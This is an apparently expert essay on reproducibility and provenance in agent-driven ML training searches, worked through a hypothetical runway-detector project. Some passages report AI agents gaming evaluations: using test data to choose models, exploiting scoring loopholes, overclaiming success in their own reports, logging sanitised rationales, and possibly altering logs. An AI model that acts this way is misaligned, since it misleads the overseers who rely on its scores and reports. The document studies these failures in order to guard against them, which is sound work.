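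Requiring a large enough margin can prevent most false gains. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studies loops in which a language model revises text such as a prompt. It proves that if the margin is larger than the error in the measured gain, every accepted edit very probably raises the true average score. However, the loop then accepts fewer edits and needs more evaluation data. In simulations that met these conditions, it still achieved most of the gain it would have achieved with exact scores. The loop in *Infinity Machine* (2026) treats changes of up to 0.03 as noise, and it also holds any gain above 0.3 as suspiciously large until a person reviews it.

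Hu and Tang found less benefit from stricter acceptance rules. Under one rule, their loop chose a candidate on half of the evaluation items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Whole searches using this rule ended 1.6 points lower than searches that kept the best-scoring candidate, with a standard error of 1.2. A conventional 5% significance test lost 7 to 12 points on one task because it rejected too many real improvements. Strict confirmation may therefore be more useful for reporting a gain honestly than for finding a better model.

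Staged testing gives more runs to promising edits. The runway team could run all 100 edits once, the best ten four more times, and the best two 16 more times, which takes 172 runs plus 16 for the baseline. The first stage is the weak point because an edit with a real gain of 0.3 points has only about a 40% chance of reaching the top ten among 99 useless ones.

A first stage with shorter training runs uses even less compute, but an edit that helps early in training may not help later. *ReVision3D* (2026), which describes a search for ways to train medical-imaging models, estimated its noise at 0.050 from two repeats of the starting recipe. An agent then proposed ten recipes, each run for 100 steps. Three appeared to pass, but the gains of the two strongest shrank to 0.046 and 0.017 when they were run for 400 steps, and neither was accepted. Two repeats are too few to estimate noise reliably,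 so the gain of 0.046 might still be real.

### Reusing the evaluation data

Rerunning with new seeds corrects for luck in training, but not for luck in the choice of evaluation data. If the runway team scores every edit on the same 4,000 validation images, the agent will also favour scripts that happen to suit those images. The winning script could then score well with every seed and still be no better on new flights.

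Hu and Tang measured this effect in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions. They scored every candidate on the same small set of items and checked the results on 600 held-out items. The final score exceeded the held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. They also scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop never used for selection. This took a tenth of the evaluation budget and removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

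A team can slow the overfitting by telling the agent only whether the harness accepted each edit. Hamm and Zhang prove that one hidden evaluation set can remain valid for many decisions this way, because a few yes-or-no answers reveal little about it. But the guarantee is loose. With 4,000 images, 100 edits and ten acceptances, the same kind of counting argument bounds the error only to within roughly 8 points, far more than the gains the runway team is looking for.

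Test data can also leak into a search unintentionally, which Piga and Forgione call implicit test leakage. One source is the test scores that ASIA logged and the agent was supposed to ignore. Another is published research, which usually reports results on the same public test sets, so an agent with information about which methods did well has indirect information about the test data. Piga and Forgione gave their agent summaries of the papers that introduced its two benchmarks, and the language model's training data may have included other papers. Hiding the test scores would not remove the information the agent has from publications.

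Before their main experiments, Zhong and colleagues gave agents 12 tasks with the original code and data, and found severe gaming of the evaluation in five of them. In some cases the agent used test data to choose a model or its settings. The researchers then kept the test set out of the agent's environment and had a separate agent do the final scoring. A third agent checked the records and found no further cheating. For every benchmark, at least one agent still improved on the published model.

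### A holdout opened after the search

Shin's protocol, published at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia in August 2026, ends by scoring the selected script once on a holdout, which is data that no part of the search has used. In his test, the agent looked for better ways to combine professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth. The search used data up to the end of 2016, and Shin assembled the holdout, 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025, only after the agent had finished.

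The table gives each method's forecast error divided by that of a simple average of the forecasters, so a value below 1 means the method was more accurate than the simple average.

| Search | Experiments | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three methods lost much of their advantage, and the third became worse than the simple average, because they had overfit to one period of economic history. The search scores did not predict this, since the third method was ahead of the first there. Reruns would not have revealed the problem either, because Shin's instructions required a fixed seed for any random step, so rerunning a script on the search data should return the same score.

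The saved scripts helped locate the problem. The agent's last major change in search 3 was to blend in a second forecasting method, which improved the score on the search data. But the final version did worse on the holdout, with a relative error of 1.089, compared with 1.005 and 1.020 for two earlier versions without the blend.

With only thirty-six quarters to compare, even the best method's advantage over the simple average could be luck (one-sided p = 0.127). Shin also warns that the language model may have learned about the holdout years during its training, which would make the agent's methods look better than they are. An agent with internet access could also download the data, so he suggests disabling access during the search.

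A holdout for the runway detector would have to be large. Suppose the old and new models disagree on whether they marked the runway correctly in 2% of images. Detecting a true difference of 0.3 points with 80% power would then take about

n = 2.80² × 0.02 / 0.003² ≈ 17,400 images

and more if many of them come from the same landings. Xwing's certification set had 3,488. The team could collect a smaller holdout to catch a serious loss of accuracy, and use reruns with new seeds to judge small gains.

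The holdout also works only once. If the result is disappointing and the team sends the agent back to the search, the next winner needs to be tested on new images.

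## Provenance records as a substitute for repetition

A provenance record identifies the inputs, actions and actors behind each artefact. An assessor can use it to reconstruct an agent's search even if nobody could repeat the search exactly, much as accident investigators reconstruct a flight from its recorders.

An assessor tests whether such a record is complete by working backwards from the delivered weights. For every artefact along the way, the record must contain its hash, the step that produced it, everything that step read, and the person or program responsible. The chain ends at items from outside the project, such as the original camera frames or a downloaded network. A record can be complete even if the GPUs are nondeterministic and the hosted language model no longer exists.

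A complete record lets an assessor check whether the team followed its declared process, but not whether that process would produce a similar model again. For the runway detector, the record would support the data tracing EASA asks for under DM-07-4. The team still has to train more than once to provide evidence of reproducible training under LM-07-SL.

### The PROV model

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a general vocabulary for provenance. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. An agent can be a person, an organisation or a running program, so the engineer, the harness and the development agent are all agents in this sense.

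Because an entity has fixed aspects, `train.py` before and after an edit counts as two entities. The main relations are these:

| Relation | Example from the runway search |
|---|---|
| used | The training run used script 37 |
| wasGeneratedBy | The weights were generated by the training run |
| wasDerivedFrom | Script 37 was derived from the previous best script |
| wasAssociatedWith | The training run was associated with the harness |
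| wasAttributedTo | Script 37 was attributed to the development agent |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The development agent acted on behalf of the engineer who started the search |

Under the last relation, the engineer keeps some responsibility for what the agent does. PROV can also record the plan an agent was following, which here would be the instruction file. A set of provenance statements can have its own provenance, so an assessor can see who or what recorded them.

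Derivation requires more than a chain of use and generation. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, the development agent reads the whole log before edit 37, but not every row necessarily influenced the edit.

### Edit 37 as a graph

PROV predates language-model agents and has no types for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. In this extension, a model call uses a prompt and a particular model, and generates a response. A tool call, such as one that edits a file, can then draw on that model call. The new types fit into the same graph as ordinary computing steps.

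In the runway search, edit 37 brightened some training images and raised accuracy from 95.5% to 95.9%. Its graph could look like this, with activities in square brackets and arrows running forward in time:

```
instructions, log, previous script        → [build prompt]  → prompt 37
prompt 37, language model                 → [model call]    → response 37
response 37, previous script              → [edit]          → script 37
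script 37, images, container image        → [training run]  → weights 37
weights 37, validation images, evaluator  → [evaluation]    → score of 95.9%
score of 95.9%, previous best of 95.5%    → [decision]      → "keep"
```

The development agent is responsible for the edit, and the harness is responsible for the training run, the evaluation and the decision. The engineer's later approval of baseline 8 would add another activity, with her as the responsible agent.

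The team can follow the graph in both directions. Suppose the image library that the agent installed at edit 31 is faulty. If the graph includes installed packages, the team can find every training run that used the library and follow the arrows forward to the affected weights. The team can also start from faulty weights and trace back to the prompt that preceded the edit.

A complete graph can also rule out an influence, since an activity cannot be affected by something it has not used. Piga and Forgione could not rule out that their agent had used the test scores in its log. An assessor could do so if a complete graph showed no path from the test scores to any prompt. A path would show only that the influence was possible.

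Souza and colleagues demonstrated their system on a planned workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A language model chooses the control settings for each layer, and each decision feeds into the next, so one error can spread through the whole part. The demonstration shows that users can trace such an error, but it does not measure how often the graph misses a step. The first implementation records only the agent's name and identifier, although the underlying provenance model allows for the versions the runway team would need.

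### Using the graph to decide what to rerun

A provenance graph usually describes work that is already finished. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, use one to control the work, in a scheme they call execution lineage. Each step v gets an identity

kᵥ = h(σᵥ, xᵥ, {kᵤ : u feeds directly into v})

where h is a hash function, σᵥ the specification of the step, xᵥ the hash of its inputs, and kᵤ the identity of a step it depends on. If kᵥ is unchanged, the system restores the saved output. If kᵥ has changed, the system runs the step again, along with every step downstream of it.

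In a pipeline that crops images, trains a detector and evaluates it, correcting the evaluator changes only the evaluation step's identity, so the team keeps the trained weights and evaluates them again. Changing the crop changes the identities of all three steps. "Replay" in this scheme means restoring a stored result, so it works even when the step was a language-model call that would give a different answer today.

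Rosen and Rosen tested the scheme on a policy memo about expanding remote medical care, with three runs per condition. In one test, they changed material about staff recruitment that the memo did not depend on. The graph-based system left the memo untouched in all three runs, while two ordinary agents rewrote it every time. One of these agents added recruitment material to the memo in two of its three runs, and the other, which had been told what had changed, did so in all three.

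In the other test, the researchers edited the criteria behind the memo's recommendation. Every system updated the memo correctly, but only the graph-based one kept the intermediate documents fully consistent with it. It took 74 seconds, while the ordinary agents took 31 to 39. The comparison is small. Only the graph-based system received the dependency graph, so its success in the first test follows almost directly from its design. The ordinary agents' results are more informative because they suggest that telling an agent what changed is not enough to protect unrelated work.

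For a training search, the scheme depends on the declared inputs. If a step's specification omits the GPU driver, upgrading the driver doesn't change the step's identity, and the system restores weights that the current machine might no longer produce.

If the team corrects some labels, the score of edit 1 changes. This changes the agent's log, and with it the prompt for edit 2 and everything after it. Strictly applying the rule would require a new search. The team can avoid this by treating the winning script as a fixed input, as if a person had written it, and rerunning only the training and evaluation. The new weights would have a clear origin, but the recorded reasons for the edits would still refer to scores from the old labels.

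### Reasons that may be false

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that automate research, describes provenance graphs as the strongest of the record-keeping methods it reviews, but identifies two gaps. An agent may log a sanitised rationale while acting on a different one, and steps taken outside the instrumented system are not recorded.

In the runway search, response 37 might give low sun as the reason for brightening the images, but the agent might have chosen the edit because brightening is common in published code. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can, in general, faithfully reconstruct an agent's reasoning from saved states. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which describes a research assistant that logs its own agent's actions, cites earlier findings that models' accounts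 of their reasoning are unreliable.

An assessor can treat the rationale as a claim and look for evidence in the rest of the graph. If the agent says it responded to poor results in low sun, the prompt should contain those results. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that PROV and ordinary logs show what a system ran but not why a claim is correct, and that each claim should be linked to the evidence for and against it. For edit 37, a claim of better detection in low sun should link to the accuracy on low-sun images before and after the edit, because the overall score of 95.9% would be weak evidence.

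If the company uses the agent's rationale to justify a design choice in a safety case, the justification needs support that does not depend on the agent's account.

### Steps that leave no trace

In the overnight run reported by O'Reilly, a linter changed a learning rate after the agent wrote it and before training began. A graph built from Git commits would omit this change and show only that the agent wrote 0.5 and then trained the model. If the harness hashes the script as the training program reads it, the gap becomes visible, because the run used a file that no recorded activity generated.

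A provenance record can miss steps that change no files. For example, an engineer might compare three finished models' test results and pick the best model. All the hashes would match, and the provenance graph would show a single evaluation of the delivered model. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) includes selection decisions, the candidates and their scores, and human interventions in its minimum record for a scientific agent. People have to enter some of this information themselves, unless the system requires them to use the agent's logged interface.

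Brueckner and colleagues have the application log each of the agent's tool calls and compare the working folder before and after each command to see which files changed. The application labels a link between a step and a file "observed" if it is clear which step changed the file, "inferred" if a neighbouring step could have made the change, and "declared" if the model merely asserted the link. An assessor can then concentrate on the doubtful links.

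The application still does not record library versions, random seeds or work on remote machines. The agent has no tool for writing to the log, but it could presumably alter the log with a shell command, because the log is a plain-text file in the project folder and the agent runs commands with the researcher's own permissions. The runway team could prevent this by sending the log to a machine where the agent cannot write.

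Published research systems often release less than a complete record. Ding and colleagues examined the full papers for 24 systems that can be run, and found the following:

| Released or disclosed | Systems out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How the reported result was selected | 16 (67%) |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |

The shortage of traces matters because an agent can report a number that no run produced, even when its code looks plausible. With a trace, a reader can match the number to an output file from a particular run.

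One person coded the papers. A second person recoded ten systems using only abstracts, and agreed with the first on released artefacts in 90% of cases and on selection policy in 60%. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code ran. The figures describe what researchers publish, and companies may keep traces they do not release.

### What hashes and signatures add

File hashes alone do not show whether someone has deleted or reordered entries in the log. To protect the log, the harness can link its entries in a chain:

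Hᵢ = h(eᵢ, Hᵢ₋₁)

where eᵢ is entry i and Hᵢ₋₁ is the hash that closed the previous entry. Suppose someone deletes the row for a failed edit 12. Every later hash changes, including the last one. If the assessor received the last hash on the morning after the search, the altered log will not match it. Without a copy held elsewhere, someone with write access could recompute the whole chain and leave no sign of the change.

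To show where the log came from, the harness digitally signs the last hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that log. The private key must be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could sign in the harness's name. The team can also hash the checkpoints during training so that an assessor can later recheck part of the run.

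Neither method can show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. If the harness logs a learning rate of 0.5 while the program uses 0.3, the signature on the false entry will still be valid. Brueckner and colleagues describe a similar limit for files produced by a helper agent. Their application hashes the files when it collects them, which may be some time after the helper wrote them. Comparing hashes later therefore shows only whether the files have changed since collection.

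Signatures cannot show that the record is complete either. The runway team could run five searches, sign all five logs and hand over only the most convincing. To make this harder, the assessor could require the team to submit a hash of the baseline and instructions before each search, and later to account for every search it registered. The team could still run a search without registering it, so the assessor would also want the GPU usage records.

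### Giving the record to someone who was not there

A practical way to test a record is to give it to someone who had no part in the work. The runway team could give its archive and a clean machine to an engineer from another department who cannot contact the team. She would have to identify the images and script used to produce the delivered weights, find out why edit 12 failed, and start the training. Any question she cannot answer from the archive indicates a missing or unclear item.

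Records that people make are often not enough to reproduce a computation. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), cited by Brueckner and colleagues, tried to run 10,388 published biomedical notebooks whose declared software they could install. Only 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 of those reproduced the original result. The most common cause of failure was a software library that was missing or would not load.

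Researchers now also use agents as the outsiders who try to reproduce a result. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. For each paper, they chose in advance one result to reproduce, a tolerance and a GPU-time budget. Each agent received the paper and whatever its authors had released, and made one attempt. A separate language model graded the attempt from the logs and output files, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with human graders' verdicts.

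| What the paper's authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code, with public data | 33 | 5 (15%) |

Across all four agents, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded. Lack of computing power rarely caused failure, since unsuccessful attempts used 29% of their budget on average. In 63 attempts, the agent rewrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 38, it measured the wrong released file or model. For seven papers, the released settings contradicted the paper, so even a careful outsider would have had to guess which to follow.

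Another 76 attempts followed the method faithfully but produced results outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions on the same machines for comparison, so they could not tell how many of these misses came from run noise and how many from the agent.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, ran a similar test of five setups on 85 claims from ten papers. The original authors supplied the procedures and materials, and specialists turned them into tasks. The setups included Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with models from early 2026. The best setup reproduced 53% of the claims and the worst 23%.

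Success again depended heavily on how much material had been released. The setups succeeded on 37% to 71% of the claims when they had the custom code, models or data that a claim depended on. When they had to reconstruct the procedure mainly from the paper, all but the best had success rates near zero. A separate check used a model that could read the materials but not run anything. It usually understood the claim but often failed to recover the exact parameters needed to test it. One agent got almost exactly the reported value but used a different subset of the data, so it had not tested the claim.

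These success rates depend partly on the agents' ability. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models, which might have done better, because of their cost. They also cite Raff (2019), who reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. This suggests that a persistent expert can recover more from a paper than these agents did. On CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun code that is already known to work, recent models complete nearly every task. The runway team should therefore run its own archive on a clean machine before giving it to anyone else.

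The team could cheaply use an agent as the outsider in its test, since each attempt cost about $12 in RECLAIM. A confirmed success would be good evidence that the archive contains what a newcomer needs. After a failure, someone would have to read the log to see whether the archive or the agent was at fault. The team also could not rely on the agent's own report of success, since one of the agents in RECLAIM claimed 43 successes when the grader confirmed only ten.

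### Results that survive an unrepeatable search

*Infinity Machine* describes a system whose agents worked on fourteen research problems over six days in October 2026. For each published result, the system's developer deposited the solution, the program that verifies it, the task text, the agents' notebooks and search code, and a hash of every file. He concedes that running the search again would produce different proposals.

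Some results can be checked without repeating the run that produced them. One agent found a 44-gate circuit that prepares a state used in quantum error correction. Anyone can simulate the circuit and check that it produces the right state, without knowing how the agent found it. Repeating the search could show how reliably the system finds such circuits, but it would not add evidence that this one is correct.

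The agents exploited weaknesses in the scoring four times, and in two of those cases they described the exploit in their notebooks before the developer noticed it in the scores. In a search for planets in telescope data, one agent wrote that certain kinds of event earned extra credit with no limit, then submitted 240 supposed sightings of one kind and 39 of another. An archive of only the final list and its score would not have shown that the agent did this intentionally.

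The system's core program records the agents' tool calls directly rather than relying on their reports. Even so, three runs that crashed or were cut off before scoring are missing from the records. The developer has also not yet deposited the files for a chip design or for three fully automated searches. He reports that lessons carried over from one session to the next mainly through notes he wrote between sessions. An assessor who had only the tool calls would credit the agents with progress that depended partly on him.

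In one of the automated searches, an agent reversed the scoring, so a better solution would have received a lower score. Several automated checks missed the mistake. The logs were detailed enough for the developer to explain it afterwards, but keeping them had not prevented it.

The runway detector is harder to check than a quantum circuit. No program can prove from its weights that it will find every runway, so the archive has to include test results on independent images. For a claim about the training pipeline, the closest comparison in *Infinity Machine* is a search for a better small language model, in which the evaluator retrained every candidate from its code before scoring it, because the saved weights alone could not show that the code would produce a good model.

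## Statistical reproducibility: reruns that agree within a tolerance

The runway team has to retrain to find out whether its pipeline would produce a similar detector again. Unless training is deterministic and runs on the original type of GPU, the new weights will probably differ from the old ones, so the team has to decide how similar the two models must be.

Training runs are statistically reproducible if their results agree within a stated tolerance. A claim of statistical reproducibility is incomplete without the measured property, the tolerance, the number of runs, and what was allowed to change between them, such as the seed or the hardware.

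### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose the team replaces its GPUs and trains several detectors on the old machines and several on the new ones. Let a be the accuracy of a detector from the old machines and a′ that of a detector from the new ones. The weakest requirement is that the average accuracies differ by less than a margin Δ:

|E[a] − E[a′]| < Δ

Comparing only average scores can hide a serious change. For example, runs on the old machines might score around 95.0% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while half the runs on the new machines score 96% and the other half 94%. The averages are equal, but someone who trains once on the new machines has an even chance of getting a detector that is a point worse than the old average.

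A requirement on the whole distribution of scores would catch this. One common measure is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

max over x of |P(a ≤ x) − P(a′ ≤ x)| ≤ ε

In the example the gap is about 0.5, because half of the new runs score 94% or less and almost none of the old ones do. Real training runs can split in a similar way. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (2026) reports on small networks that grow a picture of a flower or a heart cell by cell. All ten runs with asynchronous training passed the quality test. With synchronous training, three of ten passed and the pattern died out in six, so an average over those ten runs would describe none of them.

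Agreement on individual inputs is stricter still. Engineers measure it by churn, the share of inputs on which two models f and f′ give different answers:

C(f, f′) = P(f(x) ≠ f′(x))

For the runway detector, the team can count a disagreement whenever one model marks the runway correctly and the other does not. Two detectors could both score 95% but disagree on as many as 10% of the images, with one missing mostly snowy runways and the other mostly runways in low sun. If they disagree on only 0.2% of the images, their accuracies differ by at most 0.2 percentage points.

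The strongest requirement, formal replicability, is that two runs return exactly the same model even though they trained on different data.

### The same output from fresh data

Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, gave this idea a mathematical definition. Let A be a learning algorithm, S₁ and S₂ two independent samples from the same source, and r the algorithm's internal randomness, which both runs share. The algorithm is ρ-replicable if, for every possible source,

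Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

The researchers first called this property "reproducibility" and later switched to "replicability" to follow the Association for Computing Machinery's usage. Theorists still use the same definition, for example in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026).

For the runway detector, ρ = 0.05 would mean that two teams who each collected their own 40,000 images and shared only a seed would get identical weights at least 95% of the time. Bitwise reproducibility requires identical weights only when the data are also identical. EASA interprets reproducibility as low variance, which also concerns models trained on fresh data but requires them only to be similar.

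For a simple estimate, an algorithm can achieve this by rounding to a randomly shifted grid. Suppose two teams estimate what share of approaches take place in low sun, and get 12.2% and 12.4%. If both round to the middle of a two-point interval (10 to 12, 12 to 14 and so on), both report 13%. But if the true share were exactly 12%, their estimates would often fall on opposite sides of the boundary, however much data they collected. So both teams use the shared randomness r to shift the grid by the same random amount. A boundary then falls between estimates 0.2 points apart with probability 0.2/2, or 10%.

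Halving that probability with the same grid requires estimates that are twice as close together, which takes four times as much data. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that the overall increase in data, a factor of about 1/ρ², is close to the minimum for estimates of this kind. For ρ = 0.05, the factor is on the order of 400.

The shared randomness is essential. *Replicability and stability in learning* (Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2023) shows that, apart from trivial cases, a replicable algorithm has to be randomised, and that if the two runs do not share their randomness, then for many learning tasks no algorithm can bring the probability of identical outputs close to 1. Sharing is easy in practice because r corresponds to the seed, as *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) points out.

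The output of a replicable algorithm hardly depends on which examples were in the sample, so the algorithm cannot have memorised them, and its performance on the training data is a good guide to its performance on new data. Impagliazzo and colleagues construct such algorithms for averages, medians, frequent items and linear classifiers, but not for neural networks. In the runway training, different images in the first batch change the first gradient, and the weights diverge from there. The team could use random rounding for a small decision, such as the confidence above which the detector reports a runway, but for the weights it needs one of the weaker kinds of agreement.

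### Showing that two averages are close enough

To show that the new GPUs produce equally accurate detectors, the team first chooses a margin for the difference in accuracy, say 0.5 percentage points. The team needs to justify this margin on safety grounds, because for a detector that is 95% accurate, losing 0.5 points means 10% more errors.

The team then trains five detectors on each type of machine and finds a standard deviation of 0.3 points in both groups. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two averages differ by at least the margin, and the team has to rule that out in both directions. The difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of

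0.3 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.19 points

With ten runs in total, a test at the 5% level in each direction has to allow for 1.86 standard errors. The observed difference d therefore passes if

|d| + 1.86 × 0.19 < 0.5, or |d| < 0.15

If the old machines average 95.0%, the team has shown equivalence if the new ones average 94.9% but not if they average 94.8%, even though the observed loss of 0.2 points is well inside the margin. With so few runs, two identical pipelines would pass the test only about 55% of the time. With ten runs on each side, the threshold rises to about 0.27 points and identical pipelines pass about 95% of the time.

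Many teams would instead run an ordinary significance test and report no significant difference. This test starts by assuming that the averages are equal. With five runs on each side, it detects a difference only if the observed gap exceeds 0.44 points, so if the new machines actually lower accuracy by 0.3 points, it will miss the loss about 70% of the time. With two runs on each side and the same standard deviation, the gap would have to exceed 1.3 points. A team could therefore make a reassuring result more likely by doing fewer runs. An equivalence test gives teams a reason to do more runs, since two runs on each side with this much noise could never pass.

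An assessor who repeats the training only once learns even less, because the scores from two runs of the same pipeline differ by more than 0.8 points about one time in twenty. One rerun can therefore expose only a large fault.

### How much of the spread is real

Part of the 0.3-point standard deviation between reruns comes from the limited number of test images, so the detectors' true quality varies less than their scores do.

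Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. He then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Each network made its mistakes almost independently from image to image, so some networks scored higher by chance. Jordan estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy at 0.033 points.

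For a two-way decision, he derives a simple approximation for the part of the variance that comes from the test set:

variance ≈ e / 2n

where e is the error rate and n the number of test images. It holds if the true variation is small and the networks are calibrated as a group, so that when 30% of them give a certain answer, that answer is right about 30% of the time. If it applies to the runway detector, with e = 0.05 and n = 4,000, the test images alone account for a standard deviation of 0.25 points. Of the observed 0.3, only √(0.3² − 0.25²) ≈ 0.17 would be real variation between detectors. Quadrupling the test set to 16,000 images would cut the total to about 0.21, and the team would then need half as many training runs for the same comparison.

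Jordan found two exceptions. The first was fine-tuning BERT-large, a large language model, which was unstable, and almost all of the 2.24-point standard deviation between runs was real. The second was testing on data that differed from the training data. For networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the true standard deviation was 0.034 points on the usual test images but 0.257 on sketches of the same objects.

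He also found that doubling the best learning rate raised the observed standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, although he estimates that the true variance rose fivefold. A development agent that raises the learning rate could therefore make a pipeline less reproducible while barely changing the observed spread of scores.

Models that generate text add another kind of noise, because the same weights can score differently when evaluated twice. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) separate this evaluation noise from training noise in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, the OpenThoughts-Agent paper. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter language model on programming tasks, and evaluated one checkpoint twice on every benchmark. Most of the paired scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but on a benchmark with only 50 tasks, the two scores differed by about 11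 points.

The researchers then compared three training runs from the same starting checkpoint. The runs averaged between 20.2% and 21.8% on the main benchmarks and between 26.5% and 28.5% on benchmarks held out during development. They differed by 1.5 points on a benchmark with 500 tasks, and by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks. Raoof and colleagues conclude that most of the variation on individual benchmarks is evaluation noise, and that a gain of about five points from reinforcement learning is too large to be training noise.

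Their conclusion is plausible, but three runs are too few to measure the spread precisely. The standard deviation on the main benchmarks was 0.8 points, and if the scores are normally distributed, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.4 to 5 points. The runs were also not exact reruns, because the researchers saved checkpoints from different steps and used a different learning rate for one run. These differences may have widened the spread. The choice of step matters in this pipeline because the reward later collapsed from about 0.51 to 0.14, and the researchers kept a checkpoint from before the collapse.

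### Reruns with the same score and different answers

Jordan's result is reassuring about accuracy but not about predictions on individual images. Two networks with the same accuracy will often be wrong about different images if they make their mistakes independently.

In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared two sources of noise. They fixed the seed and left the GPU's arithmetic uncontrolled in one set of runs, then controlled the arithmetic and varied the seed in another. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy under uncontrolled arithmetic had a standard deviation of only 0.05 points, but pairs of networks disagreed on 14.7% of the test images. Varying the seed instead produced 14.9% disagreement, and both sources together produced about the same or only slightly more. Summers and Dinneen likewise found that nondeterminism in the GPU library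 can matter as much as changing all the initial weights. A team that fixes the seed but not the arithmetic therefore gains very little agreement between reruns.

The variation is larger for small groups of images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the standard deviation of accuracy for a single class was up to 23 times that for all classes together. Much of this is small-sample noise, since each class has only 100 test images. In a classification task on celebrity portraits, few of the positive examples were men, and the rate at which the network missed them varied 4.6 times as much as the overall rate.

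Changing the type of GPU has similar effects. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes models trained on different GPU types that had similar accuracy but made very different predictions. *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning* (2023) reports that hardware choice affects accuracy more for some demographic groups than for others.

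D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why such differences can matter in use. They call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. Those models may have learned different rules, differences that testing on such data does not reveal. To look for them, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the seed, and fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from one set of pretrained weights. They tested both groups on distorted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

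| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images gave almost no indication of how well it would handle distorted ones, so choosing the best-scoring rerun would not have helped. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of the ImageNet photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet. Pairs of BiT copies, which used a better network and shared a starting point, still disagreed on 6% and 25%.

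In one of their medical examples, they fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting point. The networks performed similarly on images from the camera types in the training data, but their performance varied more on a camera type that none of them had seen. Similarly, two runway detectors that had performed equally well might perform differently if the supplier of the aircraft's camera changes the lens.

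D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the training data that affects every model in the same way. If every sunny image in the runway data came from one airport, all the reruns might learn the same false cue. Comparing reruns can expose underspecification, but it would miss a shared flaw like this because the reruns would agree.

### A rare failure that the average hides

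The main objection to statistical reproducibility is that reruns can pass every test on averages and still differ in the individual predictions that matter most. Two detectors that are each 98% accurate can disagree on up to 4% of images if they never misclassify the same image. Jordan cites earlier work in which two reruns disagreed about as often as each made errors, so 2% would be more typical.

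Suppose wet runways at night make up 0.5% of the test images. The approved detector finds 90% of them and a rerun finds only 40%. The rerun's overall accuracy falls by 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 points, which is inside the 0.5-point margin. Even a rerun that missed every one of them would lose only 0.45 points. Training more detectors would not solve this, because it would only make the estimate of overall accuracy more precise.

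The team can test each operating condition separately. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test that would suit the detector. The team can split its existing images by light and weather, or test on images from a new source, such as an unfamiliar airport. It can also alter individual images, for example by darkening them, and check that the detector still marks the same runway.

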